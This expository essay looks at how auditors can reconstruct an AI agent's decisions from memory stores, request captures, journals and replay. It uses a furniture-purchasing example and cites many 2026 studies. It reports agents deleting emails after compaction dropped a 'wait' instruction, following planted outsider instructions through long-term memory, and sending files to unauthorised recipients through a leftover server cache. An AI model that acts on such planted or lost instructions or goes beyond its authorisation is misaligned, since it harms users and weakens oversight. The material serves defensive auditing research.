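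Memory systems also perform poorly when one fact depends on another. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 100 controlled episodes. In the default configuration, their average accuracy was 3 per cent on one kind of task that requires reasoning about such dependencies and 1 per cent on another. If the company preferred B because of a discount, a memory store may contain both the preference and the news that the discount has ended. The auditor would then find that both records accurately report what people said, but that the agent still acted on the older one.

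### Instructions lost in compaction

The memory software may receive only a summary of the original conversation. If the model extracts memories from a session after compaction, whatever the summary omits never reaches the store. Shah and Kathrotia point out that paraphrasing errors can be stored as facts this way.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Lost in Context Compaction* that an agent can break an instruction when a summary of its session omits it. They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the session exceeded 100,000 tokens, a model summarised it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 runs. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 runs, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the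 instruction.

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 runs. By subtraction, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 runs where the instruction was missing and in 2 of the 25 where it was present. An auditor with a perfect copy of the model input from one of those 28 runs would find no instruction to wait, and might conclude that the user had never given one.

The same researchers built a larger test called ConPACT. They inserted instructions of this kind into long recorded sessions, compacted the sessions with several methods, and had a model check whether each instruction was still there. On average, the methods kept 17 per cent of the instructions. Two methods that do not use a large language model kept practically none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent depending on the setting. On one set of sessions, retention reached about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens and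 fell as the sessions grew longer. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of a further 126 instructions, which people had written in real software bug reports.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found far smaller losses in everyday use. They extracted 269 user instructions from 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent, then checked whether each instruction appeared in the next summary. The summaries kept 81 per cent of the instructions, or 75.5 per cent according to a second model used as judge.

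The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. ConPACT mostly tested open-weight models, and many of its sessions joined unrelated conversations together, so an inserted instruction had little to do with the surrounding text. The 44 sessions came from Claude Code, and their instructions concerned the work being done. Salle and colleagues also looked only at the first summary after each instruction, and losses can build up when a harness summarises its own summaries. In a separate experiment, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted only 0.51.

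In the 44 sessions, the summaries lost 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that the agent can recover the goal from its own files, while a limit such as "don't touch the payment code" exists only in the conversation. If so, compaction tends to remove the instructions an auditor needs to judge whether the agent went too far.

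The original text can be kept when a summary replaces it in the agent's context. In one of the tested setups, the harness wrote the full history to a file before each compaction and gave the agent its location. This did not measurably improve the agent's work, but an auditor could have used the file to see what each summary left out.

### Claims that lose their source

The preference for B may not have come from the employee. Suppose the agent had read a brochure in which supplier B claimed that companies like this one prefer B. A model might store this as "The company prefers supplier B", which looks the same as a preference the user stated.

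In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "authority collapse" for when memory software keeps a claim but drops the information about its source that limits what the agent may do with it. To measure it, they wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim directly. In the other, the claim comes only from a tool result or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. They ran seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from existing systems such as Mem0, Graphiti and Letta, on each of seven models. They then used another model to judge whether the resulting memory entries gave a claim more authority than its source allowed.

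This happened at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations. In the other one, GPT-5.5 with the older Mem0 instructions, the model stored none of the 350 unauthorised claims, so it had none to upgrade. On average across the combinations, the models upgraded 17.8 per cent of the unauthorised claims, stored 8.2 per cent with their limits intact and left out the other 74 per cent. About two thirds of the stored claims (17.8 out of 26) therefore lost their limits.

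An auditor has to reason in the opposite direction, from an entry to its source. The models stored 61.5 per cent of the claims that users had made directly. In this benchmark, where both kinds of claim are equally common, roughly 22 per cent of the entries that look like the user's own statements would come from somewhere else:

17.8 / (17.8 + 61.5) ≈ 0.22

In a real store, the share depends on how often the agent reads such claims compared with how often users make them. It could be much lower for an assistant that mainly talks to one person, and higher for an agent that mainly reads suppliers' websites.

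The models that later acted on such entries did not distinguish between the two either. When the memories gave no source, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3 per cent of cases and completed the corresponding permitted action in 49.4 per cent. Naming the source in the memory's text reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5 per cent, whereas adding a correct authority label as a separate field to the memories without a source reduced them to 5.8 per cent. In a test that ran from conversation to action, labels assigned by a model reduced forbidden actions from 59 in 350 cases to none.

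Zhan and colleagues tested adapted instructions in a common setup, so the percentages do not measure the products. Their benchmark also assumes that a tool result can never authorise an action, though some companies would allow exceptions. Still, the label would help an auditor as well as the agent, because it has to be assigned while the source is known. Once the entry reads only "The company prefers supplier B", the auditor can recover its origin only by finding the original conversation.

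### Entries that act many sessions later

That conversation may be a long way back. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of sessions in which agents handle emails, bookings, payments and messages, and ran them with five memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. An early tool result contained an instruction from an outsider. Every later session started with a fresh context, so the instruction could affect later sessions only through memory.

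In the 93 sequences that stayed within one field of work, the agent followed the instruction in at least one later session in 14.5 per cent of runs with Mem0 and 45.7 per cent with A-MEM. The other three memory systems fell in between. The researchers had not tuned these instructions to the memory system. In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions, the effect faded for four of the systems. With Letta, which keeps some of its memory permanently in the model input, the effect still appeared in about 15 per cent of tasks more than 30 sessions later. But when the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the effect shrank for all five systems and disappeared for Letta.

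The tests involved deliberate manipulation, but the delay does not depend on bad intent, since an honest remark about desks in Lyon would pass through the same software. If the auditor examines only the session in which the agent bought the chairs, the log may be complete and still contain no sign of where the preference came from.

An agent that acts on a memory may also save a record of what it did, and that record repeats the memory's content. In these runs, between 18 and 40 per cent of the later sessions that retrieved the planted content got at least some of it from entries that the software had created or rewritten after the original session. An entry's date is therefore the date of that copy, and a preference for B dated June may come from a conversation in March.

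The contents of a memory store can also differ widely from what the agent receives. Graphiti stored the planted content in 98 per cent of the runs but returned it in only 33 per cent of later sessions. A-MEM stored it about as often and returned it in 90 per cent of later sessions.

### Rebuilding the store from saved conversations

If the company has saved every conversation but no earlier state of the memory store, the auditor could start with an empty store and rerun the memory software over the conversations up to the day of the order.

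One obstacle is that the software may extract different entries when rerun. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a memory system on the same benchmark, with identical settings and a sampling temperature of 0, which should make the model always choose its most probable output. The number of correct answers still varied between 1,199 and 1,212 out of 1,540. The paper attributes the variation to the provider's servers, borderline cases in writing memories and answering questions, and the model that marked the answers.

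A difference of 13 answers is small, but we can learn little from it about the entries themselves. Two stores can express the same fact in different words, or lose different facts and end up with the same score. A company choosing a memory system can accept that. But the auditor needs one particular entry, the preference for B, and a rebuilt store that is 99 per cent identical to the original may lack it.

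The order of processing can have a much larger effect. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, built memories twice from the same records, once in the listed order and once in reverse, without changing the text or the dates. They then measured how far the two memories drew on the same source records:

J = |V_f ∩ V_r| / |V_f ∪ V_r|

J measures the overlap between V_f and V_r, the sets of records behind the forward and the reversed memory, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For a method that groups similar records and keeps only the last arrival in each group, J was 0.057. In one example, the reversed run kept the record that answered a question about a user's happy memory of making a budget with friends, while the forward run kept a record about later financial activities.

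In 33 cases where a record that supported the right answer had dropped out, the model answered correctly 21 per cent of the time. Putting the record back raised this to 88 per cent, while adding a different record raised it to only 28 per cent. The researchers designed this grouping method to make the effect visible, so the figures do not predict what a commercial product would do. But any software that keeps one of several similar entries must also select which one to keep. A simple rule of keeping the three most recently added entries gave a J of only 0.166.

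*RoutePrism* also reports that a method for summarising conversations by topic used largely the same records in both orders but produced different text. An auditor who compared only the source identifiers would have found almost no difference.

The auditor needs the order in which the software processed the sessions. The dates of the conversations give that order if the software processes each session as soon as it ends. They may not if several employees use the agent at once, or if the system merges memories in the background at night or retries after a failure.

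The rebuilt memory also depends on how the software groups the sessions. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 19 puzzles that it could already solve without memory, and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. When it processed all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds, but when it updated its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only a little over half of them by the tenth round. An auditor who loads a year of conversations in one batch to save time may therefore rebuild a better memory than the agent had.

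The software also changes. Within a year, the company may have switched to a different extraction model, edited the writing instructions and shortened the period after which unused entries expire. The auditor would have to apply each change from the date it took effect and run the models used at the time, some of which the provider may have withdrawn.

The conversations can still show whether any employee ever expressed a preference for supplier B, and with what limits. For this reason, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the parts of a conversation that led to a memory for as long as the memory exists. But the company would have needed a snapshot or a journal of the memory store to establish what the entry contained on the day of the order.

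### Memory written anew for each request

The store is hard to rebuild because it has a long history of changes, each of which starts from the result of the last. *HabitusMem* avoids such a history by keeping the raw log of interactions and having a model write the memory anew from that log whenever the log or the request changes. It keeps no memory between requests except a cached copy, which it reuses when the same request recurs with the same history.

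Each line of the memory contains a claim, its evidence, the situations in which it applies, and its status (active, superseded or retracted). In the chair example, a line might contain the claim that the company prefers supplier B, with message 14 as evidence, desks for the Lyon office as the situation in which it applies, and active as its status. The agent, and later the auditor, could see from this line that the preference did not cover the chair order.

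To rebuild the memory for the chair order, the auditor would need the log up to that day, the request, the writing instructions and the writing model. Lu and colleagues use a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with additional training, and always take its most probable output. An operator could archive such a model and run it again on its own computers. The auditor would need only one run instead of replaying a year of updates in order, and errors in earlier memories could not carry over because the model never reads those memories.

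The auditor would also need the rule for shortening the log, because a long log does not fit into the writing model's input. In one of the paper's two benchmarks, the software keeps the beginning of each history, and in the other it keeps the beginning and the most recent interactions. The first rule could remove a later correction to the remark about Lyon, and the second could remove the remark itself if it fell in the middle of a long log.

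The evidence field also needs checking, because the writing model generates it along with the claim. Lu and colleagues checked the format of the records in their training examples, but not whether the content was true. If a record cites message 14, an auditor with the raw log can quickly look up that message and may find that it does not support the claim. But if software has merged and rewritten an entry over many months, the auditor may not be able to trace it to any particular message.

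## What can be recovered from logs alone, and what does a memory snapshot add?

The auditor would still have to know which record to check for each question even if the purchasing company had kept a tool log, a capture of every request, nightly snapshots of the memory store and a journal of every change to it.

| Record | What did the agent do? | What did the model receive? | Which memories were in the store but not retrieved? | Where did a memory come from? |
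|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool log | Yes, if it includes arguments and results | Only the tool results | No | Only if the agent saved the memory through a tool |
| Request capture | Yes, as far as later requests repeat the results | Yes, apart from state left on the server | No | Only if the text names its source, or if captures cover the memory software too |
| Memory snapshot | No | No | Yes, when compared with a request capture | Only if entries link to their sources |
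| Event journal of the memory store | Only changes to memory | No | Yes, after rebuilding the store and comparing it with a request capture | Yes, if each change includes its source |

### Why the order does not identify its cause

A full tool log shows what the agent bought, from whom and at what price. The company had a stored preference for supplier B and the agent bought from B, but the log alone does not establish that the preference caused the purchase.

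Suppose the auditor is considering two explanations. Either the model received only the preference, or it received only the policy page. The preference alone would lead to an order from B with probability 0.80, and the policy page alone with probability 0.85. Before opening the log, the auditor considers both explanations equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the order changes this to:

P(preference | order) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.485

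P(policy page | order) ≈ 0.515

The auditor initially gave each explanation a probability of 50 per cent, and now gives them 48.5 and 51.5 per cent. The order was almost equally likely under both explanations, so even an accurate log of it barely helps the auditor choose between them.

The auditor learns little from each additional order. If the same explanation holds for all of them, each order from B multiplies the odds in favour of the policy page by 0.85/0.80, or about 1.06, and each order from another supplier multiplies them by 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. If the policy page is the true explanation, 85 per cent of orders go to B. The auditor would then need roughly 350 orders to become 95 per cent sure, and few companies buy chairs that often.

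Looking for an event that the two explanations predict differently is more useful. The model wrote its search query at step 2, before it had seen the policy page. If the query was "supplier B furniture contract", the model was already leaning towards B, which supports the preference as the explanation. The quicker delivery in B's quote could also have made it lean that way, though.

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, describes the general problem that a trace contains what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the dependencies. Logging more events of the same kind does not change this.

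### What a request capture adds

An auditor with a request capture can rule out an explanation without needing a memory snapshot. If the preference is missing from every request in the run, it did not reach the model as text. In the chair example, both texts were in the request, so the auditor would learn that neither of the two explanations was right, but not which text mattered.

The auditor should read the captures of all steps, not just step 3. When Xu and colleagues judge whether an agent used a memory, they also count actions taken after the harness has removed the memory from the input, because the agent can still act on guidance it read earlier. A preference present at step 1 but gone from the input by step 3 may survive in a plan the model wrote in between.

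A captured request also may not show which sentences came from memory. "The company prefers supplier B" might be a stored entry, part of a retrieved page or something the user typed. Xu and colleagues therefore annotate each piece of memory text with its location in the request, then compare the annotation with the captured request to check that the text is there. An auditor with only the saved session history would miss any memory that the harness inserted without saving it.

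The comparison also shows how much of an entry reached the model. Suppose the stored entry was "Prefers supplier B for furniture, Lyon office only" and the harness cut it off at the comma. An auditor with a snapshot but no capture would think the model had ignored the restriction, when it never received it. If the recording cannot confirm how much of an entry reached the model, Xu and colleagues mark the entry's exposure as unknown and withhold the stored text from the model that judges the run.

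Request captures can sometimes show where a memory came from. Memory software often uses a language model to write its entries, and those calls can pass through the same recorder. If the company still had the captures from March, one of them would contain the conversation about desks in Lyon as input and "Prefers supplier B for furniture" as output. That capture would serve as a lineage record, but the company must have kept months of captures and the auditor must find the right one.

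### When the captured request is not the whole input

Even a perfect copy of a request can omit something that affected the decision. When a language model processes text, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and uses them when it processes later tokens. A server can save time by keeping these numbers between calls in a KV cache. A program that continues from a saved cache sends only the new text, and the model uses the cache in place of the earlier text.

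This can go wrong when a harness rejects a step and removes it from the history, which engineers call a rollback. If the server keeps the old cache, the model continues from text that is no longer in the harness's history. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether this changes what agents do. The agent had to send a sensitive file, and its instructions authorised only the finance desk to receive it. In a branch that the application later rejected, a document, tool result or user message named a different recipient. The application deleted the branch from its history but kept the cache, and then asked the model to finish the task.

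The researchers ran this experiment with seven open-weight models, three ways of introducing the text and three strengths of wording, for a total of 63 cases. The agent sent the file to the wrong recipient in 25 of them. The final request did not contain the wrong recipient's name in any of the 63 cases. When the researchers rebuilt the cache from the cleaned history and sent the same new text, the agent never chose the wrong recipient.

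To check that the content of the deleted text, and not just its length, caused the errors, Zhang and Yang replaced the wrong recipient's name in the rejected branch with the same number of neutral tokens. All 25 errors disappeared. Wording that only mentioned a recipient also changed 7 of 21 decisions, compared with 10 of 21 for an explicit instruction.

The same thing happened with LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents with its own rollback function. Zhang and Yang confirmed that LangGraph had removed the text from its saved state, yet the agent still sent the file to the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases across five models. LangGraph does not guarantee that the server's cache is reset, so it was working as designed. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced the errors from 25 to 14 in 45 cases.

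In Shah's notation, the action came from π(· | s_k), where s_k was the model input. With a kept cache K and newly sent text d_k, it comes from

a_k ~ π(· | K, d_k)

Normally K corresponds to the earlier history, so the distinction makes no difference, but it matters after an incomplete rollback. If the purchasing agent had read supplier B's brochure in a branch that the harness later rejected, the brochure could influence step 3 without appearing in the request for step 3. The auditor could still find the brochure in the captures from the rejected branch, if the company had kept them, but would also need to know that the server had reused the old cache.

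The 25 cases don't measure how often this happens in practice. Two of the seven models made the error in all nine of their cases, and three never made it. The problem also requires an application that keeps a session's cache across the rollback. vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for running models, avoid it because they reuse a cache only for text that is in the new request. Zhang and Yang list the internal caches of commercial providers as unknown.

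Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness record the identifier of the server's cache with each snapshot it might return to. If a provider hides its cache, the harness should record that and, after a rollback, resend the whole prompt in a way that prevents reuse of the cache.

### What a memory snapshot adds

A request capture contains the memories that the harness selected but not the ones it left out. Suppose the store also held an entry from the finance department, "Take the cheapest offer on orders under €5,000". If the search never returned that entry, the capture would not show it. The auditor would find it by comparing the capture with a snapshot of the store, and the company would learn that it needs to fix its memory search as well as the preference.

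A log of the search can provide part of this. The manifests of *Agent libOS* list the candidates that the harness considered and omitted. But if the finance entry ranked 200th and the software logged only the top 20 candidates, the entry would be missing from that list too.

A snapshot also lets the auditor rerun the search with the original query, index and ranking model. If the rerun returns the same entries as the capture, that is some evidence that the reconstruction is right. The auditor can then try other queries, for example to see whether "cheapest office chairs" would have brought up the finance entry. Without a capture to compare against, a rerun only shows what the search returns now, under the auditor's assumptions about the missing settings.

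A snapshot taken before or after the decision may not match the memory the agent had when it decided. One from the night before the order lacks anything the agent saved the next morning. One from the night after may contain a new entry such as "Bought 40 office chairs from supplier B". A rerun of the search could return this entry even though it didn't exist when the agent decided, and the result of the decision would then look like a reason for it.

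A snapshot normally does not show how an entry got its current wording. It may do so if the entry links to its sources, as in Graphiti, but then the link is the lineage record and the snapshot only copies it.

### When a journal rebuilds the memory exactly

A journal can rebuild the store exactly only if it recorded every write. A write can bypass the journal if the agent edits a memory file with a general file tool, or if an engineer corrects the database by hand. One missing write can also cause errors when later ones are replayed. For example, if the journal lacks the edit that added "Lyon office only" to an entry, every later event that copies or extends that entry will start from the wrong text.

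The journal must also store the text that a model wrote, so that nobody has to generate it again. Compare two possible events for the same consolidation:

- Replace entries 7 and 12 with "The company prefers supplier B".
- Merge entries 7 and 12.

Applying the first event always gives the same entry, but applying the second requires another call to a language model, which may produce different words or drop a different detail. Expiry rules raise a similar problem. "Delete entry 31" is safe to replay, but the result of "delete everything unused for 90 days" depends on when it runs and on a record of when the agent used each entry.

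Even with an exact journal, the auditor has to know where to stop replaying it. If the harness retrieved the preference at step 1 and a background process rewrote it before the order at step 3, replaying the journal up to the order recovers the wrong version. The harness can prevent this by saving the journal position with every retrieval.

Akka's *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?* states that replaying its event journal up to a decision exactly reconstructs the agent's state, including "the parts nobody thought to log". Akka sells the software that runs the agent and writes the journal. It says the journal contains every change to the agent's state, including tool results and reasoning steps, and the permissions in force when the agent acted. The claim is sound in principle for state that changes only through this software, provided the journal stores the results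 of model calls. The page gives no test results.

The auditor might still be unable to recover everything the model received. If the purchasing company kept its preferences in a separate memory service, the service could rewrite an entry without creating an event in Akka's journal. The journal would contain the old wording only if the harness had saved the retrieved text as part of the agent's state. To recover the full input, the auditor would also need the journal to contain the policy page as the search returned it and the rules the harness used to combine this material into the model's input.

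Akka also says that its software redacts and masks personal data before it writes an event, but does not specify whether the running agent works from the redacted text. If it does, the reconstruction would be exact, but if the agent used the original text, replay will produce a different state from the one it had. For example, if the original preference was "Marie in Lyon prefers supplier B" and the journal has only "[NAME] in Lyon prefers supplier B", the auditor can still establish that there was a preference, but not whose it was.

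Akka links its events with hashes, which protects the events in the journal. The hashes do not reveal a write that never reached the journal, and a person who controlled the whole journal could change an event and recalculate the hashes after it, unless somebody else held a signature or a copy of one of those hashes.

### Origins are often missing

An event journal shows where a memory entry came from only if the memory software records the source when it writes the entry. Two surveys suggest that researchers have paid much less attention to recording sources than to retrieving memories.

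Ding and colleagues propose that each stored item have eight fields:

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

Here v is the content, τ the time, a the authority that allows the item to influence actions, c the scope in which it applies, m the rules for changing it, p its provenance, r the links to decisions it influenced, and k its type, such as evidence or policy. For the preference, c would be desks for the Lyon office, and p would lead to the conversation in March and every later merge. According to the survey, most memory systems explicitly represent only v. An auditor of such a system can inspect the current value but cannot trace a past action to its source.

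A harness cannot detect whether an entry influenced a decision, so it can fill r only with the decisions whose inputs contained that entry. The company could then at least find all the other orders whose inputs included the faulty preference.

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored state, 88 with auditing it and 27 with rolling it back. They call their collection a scoped map of the field, not a complete census. A work can count towards audit without testing whether anyone could reconstruct a decision, so these numbers probably overstate how much is known. Ding and colleagues explain the gap by saying that auditing depends on fields that the software should have filled in earlier.

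Wang and colleagues reached a similar result from a smaller set of 71 works. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests a complete provenance chain. They also point out that software can log that one memory replaced another only if the store keeps versions under a stable key. Otherwise, somebody has to infer afterwards that "The company prefers supplier B" replaced "Prefers supplier B for furniture".

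The same survey found few reports of traces being protected against later changes. This protection matters when the company that wrote the log has an interest in what it contains. Exceptions include Aegis, which signs its records and links them with hashes. Wang and colleagues may have missed others, because they assembled their collection by following citations from fifteen starting works and no second person independently checked their classifications.

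### How much better records helped in a staged test

Shah and Kathrotia proposed that the harness write a state-transfer record whenever it moves information, and they measured how much these records would add. Each record lists the pieces of text that went in and came out, so a program can follow the links back from a bad action.

They used 240 runs of several steps each. Half were harmless and included approved purchases or similar privileged actions, compactions, merged memories and clean rollbacks. The other half contained deliberate faults of six types, with 20 runs each:

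- a web page or tool result with planted instructions and a forged source
- a user constraint lost in compaction
- a merged memory that claimed more authority than its source had
- an approval reused after a rollback
- a rollback that left the old cache on the server
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted data

They then compared how well three kinds of record revealed the faults, and removed groups of fields from the fullest one.

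| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool log | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State-transfer records, using only checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full state-transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Full records without lineage | – | – | 48.3% |
| Full records without approvals and cache identifiers | – | – | 65.0% |
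| Full records without comparisons of rewritten text | – | – | 83.3% |

The program found the faulty step in 118 of the 120 faulty runs using the full records, 20 using the tool log, and 13 using the spans, even though the tool log is simpler. The spans also led to 42 false alarms in the 120 harmless runs because they had no lasting record of approvals. Removing the lineage fields reduced the number of faulty steps found the most, to 58. The checks that needed no language model missed only constraints that were lost when a summary paraphrased them but kept every identifier.

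We should discount these figures heavily because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the record format. A reused approval is easy to find in a record that counts the uses of each approval, and practically impossible to find otherwise. Removing lineage lost 60 runs and removing approvals and cache identifiers lost 40. These are exactly the numbers of runs in three and two fault types, as we would expect if whole types of fault became invisible along with the fields that described them. The experiment is good evidence that the format captures the faults it was designed for, but it cannot show what share of real failures are of these kinds.

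All the inserted faults also occur where the harness moves information. A model can receive correct input and still choose badly, for example by misreading €3,960 as the higher price. The records would show that the input was correct, but the program would have no faulty transfer to find.

For comparison, Shah and Kathrotia cite Who&When, a benchmark of failures in systems with several agents. The best of three early methods identified the faulty step in 14.2 per cent of cases. The gap between 14.2 and 98.3 per cent suggests that finding the faulty step is much harder when the researcher did not put it there. It does not measure the value of better records, because the logs and methods were different.

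Shah and Kathrotia's design assumes that an attacker can control what the agent reads but cannot alter the harness or the log. They acknowledge that an agent might act through a channel that nobody logs, or that an attacker might flood the harness with events. The design also does not cover an operator who can rewrite the whole store. This could be a serious limitation for an outside auditor, since the operator may be the party under investigation.

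### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

Sometimes only the final text survives, for example because an employee copied it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to recover which of several agents wrote which part. The method, called implicit execution tracing, is a form of watermarking, in which software slightly changes the probabilities of words as the model generates them.

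Each agent has a secret key. Before the model chooses a token, the software raises or lowers the scores of the possible tokens in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding text. The change is too small to identify an agent from one word, but it accumulates. An auditor with a registry of the keys can calculate how well each token y_j fits the pattern of each agent a, which gives a score x_j(a). The auditor then averages the scores over a window of w tokens:

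f(t, a) = (1/w) · Σ x_j(a), with the sum over j from t to t + w − 1

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that passage. The auditor marks a boundary between two passages where one agent's lead over the others changes sharply.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8 and 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing from the text alone got less than 33 per cent right. The method beat the better of two existing watermarking schemes, which the researchers had adapted for the task, by 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points. The watermark had no statistically significant effect on accuracy in two sets of mathematics problems.

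The researchers also used Who&When to test whether the recovered names help to explain failures. With the agents' original names in the transcript, three standard methods identified the agent responsible for a failure in 35 to 54 per cent of cases. Without the names, they did so in 0 to 4.2 per cent. With names recovered by implicit tracing, the figure was 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, which is a useful improvement, but the methods still named the wrong agent, or none, in about three quarters of cases.

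The method also works only if the operator has set it up in advance. Every agent must use its key while generating text, and the auditor needs the registry. Because the software changes the model's token scores, a company that uses a model through a provider's API would generally need the provider's help. The method assumes honest agents, and heavy rewriting of the text weakens the signal.

Nian and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the tracing method, interpret these results narrowly in *Auditable Agents*. Tracing helps to assign responsibility and gives some indication of where one agent's contribution ended and another's began. It cannot be used to check whether the agents followed a policy or to repair a record that someone has altered.

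Suppose the purchasing company had used one agent to compare quotes and another to check the policy, and only their joint recommendation to the manager survived. If the agents' output was watermarked, the auditor might be able to establish that the policy agent wrote "Supplier B is our preferred supplier for furniture". The text would not show whether that agent took the sentence from the policy page or from the stored preference. A company that controlled both agents could more easily have kept their requests than watermarked their output. Watermarking is more useful to an auditor examining text from several companies that will not hand over their logs.

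## Can a recorded decision be run again?

If the purchasing company kept the model input for step 3, the auditor can try to repeat the decision. Engineers use the word "replay" for at least three operations, and the auditor can use them to answer different questions about the chair order.

| Operation | What comes from the record | What runs again | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | All model outputs and tool results | Only the harness's ordinary code | Whether the record is complete enough to lead to the same order |
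| Model rerun | The model input at step 3 | One model call | How often the model orders from B when it receives that input |
| Live rerun | The user's request | The model, the memory search and the tools | What the agent would do today |

*NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that seals records of agent runs. The paper separates playback from the other two operations because a live model may return something different each time. Only playback with stored responses is sure to give the same result.

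### Playing back recorded outputs

During playback, the harness runs as it did originally, but other software intercepts each call to the model or a tool and returns the stored response. The harness receives the recorded request for quotes, then the recorded prices, and so on up to the order, and nothing is sent to Supplier B.

The software in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks up each stored model response by a hash of the whole request, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. If the harness now inserts the rewritten preference instead of the original, the hash changes and no stored response matches it. An auditor can therefore use playback to check a rebuilt memory store. If the harness produces a request with the recorded hash, the rebuilt text is almost certainly right. A strict mode also reports an error if part of the program behaves differently during playback,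 for example because it reads the current time.

According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), playback is reliable under four conditions:

- The task, the code and the configuration are the same as before.
- The harness always does the same thing when it has the same state and receives the same responses.
- The record contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the agent's state.
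- The software checks the position and content of each request before it returns a stored response.

Playback doesn't call the model, so the model doesn't have to be deterministic. For the same reason, playback provides no evidence about whether the model would choose B again. It also can't check whether the recorded facts were true. If a forged page had given the agent a false price for supplier A, playback would reproduce the false price.

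The replay in *Faramesh* (2026) repeats only the check that allowed or blocked an action, without running the model or carrying out the action. The auditor could apply the company's approval rule to the recorded order of €4,180, or test whether a proposed new rule would have stopped it. Both uses require a record of every field in the rule, including the manager's approval.

### Testing a fix on a recorded failure

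In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) combine playback with live execution, a method they call cut-point replay. It is meant for engineers who have changed an agent's code after a failure and want to know whether the change would have prevented it.

1. The engineer marks the places in the code where a rerun could turn out differently. These are the model calls, the tool calls and the decisions about which component runs next.
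2. Each time the agent reaches a marked place, Chronicle saves the input, the output, the model version and the sampling settings. It numbers the records, so three model calls become agent[1], agent[2] and agent[3].
3. After a failure, the engineer chooses which of these calls to run live with the new code. Chronicle answers the rest from the record.
4. The agent runs again. The k-th call at each recorded place receives the k-th stored output, and the replay stops with an error if the number of calls has changed.
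5. A test checks what the agent did, for example whether a tool refused an unsafe action.

The purchasing company might change its order function to refuse orders above €4,000 without a manager's approval. The engineer would then take the model's outputs up to step 3 from the record and run only the order function live. The function would receive the original arguments and should refuse the order. Chawla and Koul recommend running destructive tools in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Without one, if the new check failed, the function would place a real order for another 40 chairs.

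Chronicle was tried on six recorded failures. In one, an agent mistook a dollar amount for a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock when the user had asked for about $1,000. For all six failures, its test rejected the original code and accepted the corrected code and versions with harmless edits. A simpler test that took every output from the record, including the tool's, rejected all versions because the new code never ran.

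Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing one comparison sign with another. The tests detected 51 of them. Of the 141 they missed, 110 had no detectable effect on the recorded case, and 31 affected only details the tests deliberately ignored. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through, but each recording covers only one case. If the company mistakenly set its limit at €4,100, the function would still refuse the recorded order for €4,180, so the test would not reveal that an order for €4,050 could go through.

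Chawla and Koul replaced the language model in all six agents with a simulation that always gave the same response. Full playback produced identical results in 20 repetitions, which shows that Chronicle stores and returns outputs correctly but not that anyone could reproduce a real model's behaviour. They also wrote the failures, corrections and tests together, and none of the agents had the loops or retries that make real failures hard to reproduce. The speed results are more general. Recording took about 23 microseconds per call, and in a separate test with a small real model it had no detectable effect on response time.

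Cut-point replay is more useful to the company's engineers than to the auditor. It can show that a new check would have stopped the order, but if it reuses the model's recorded output, it doesn't test the model's choice of supplier B.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

The auditor has to call the model to find out whether it would choose B again. Its output can vary partly because of the random draw. Setting the temperature to 0 should remove that randomness, but the same input often still produces different outputs.

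Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains this by the way computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

In the first line, the computer rounds 1004 down to 1000 twice, so both fours disappear. In the second, it adds the fours first and rounds 1008 up to 1010. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions with more digits, but their order can still change the result.

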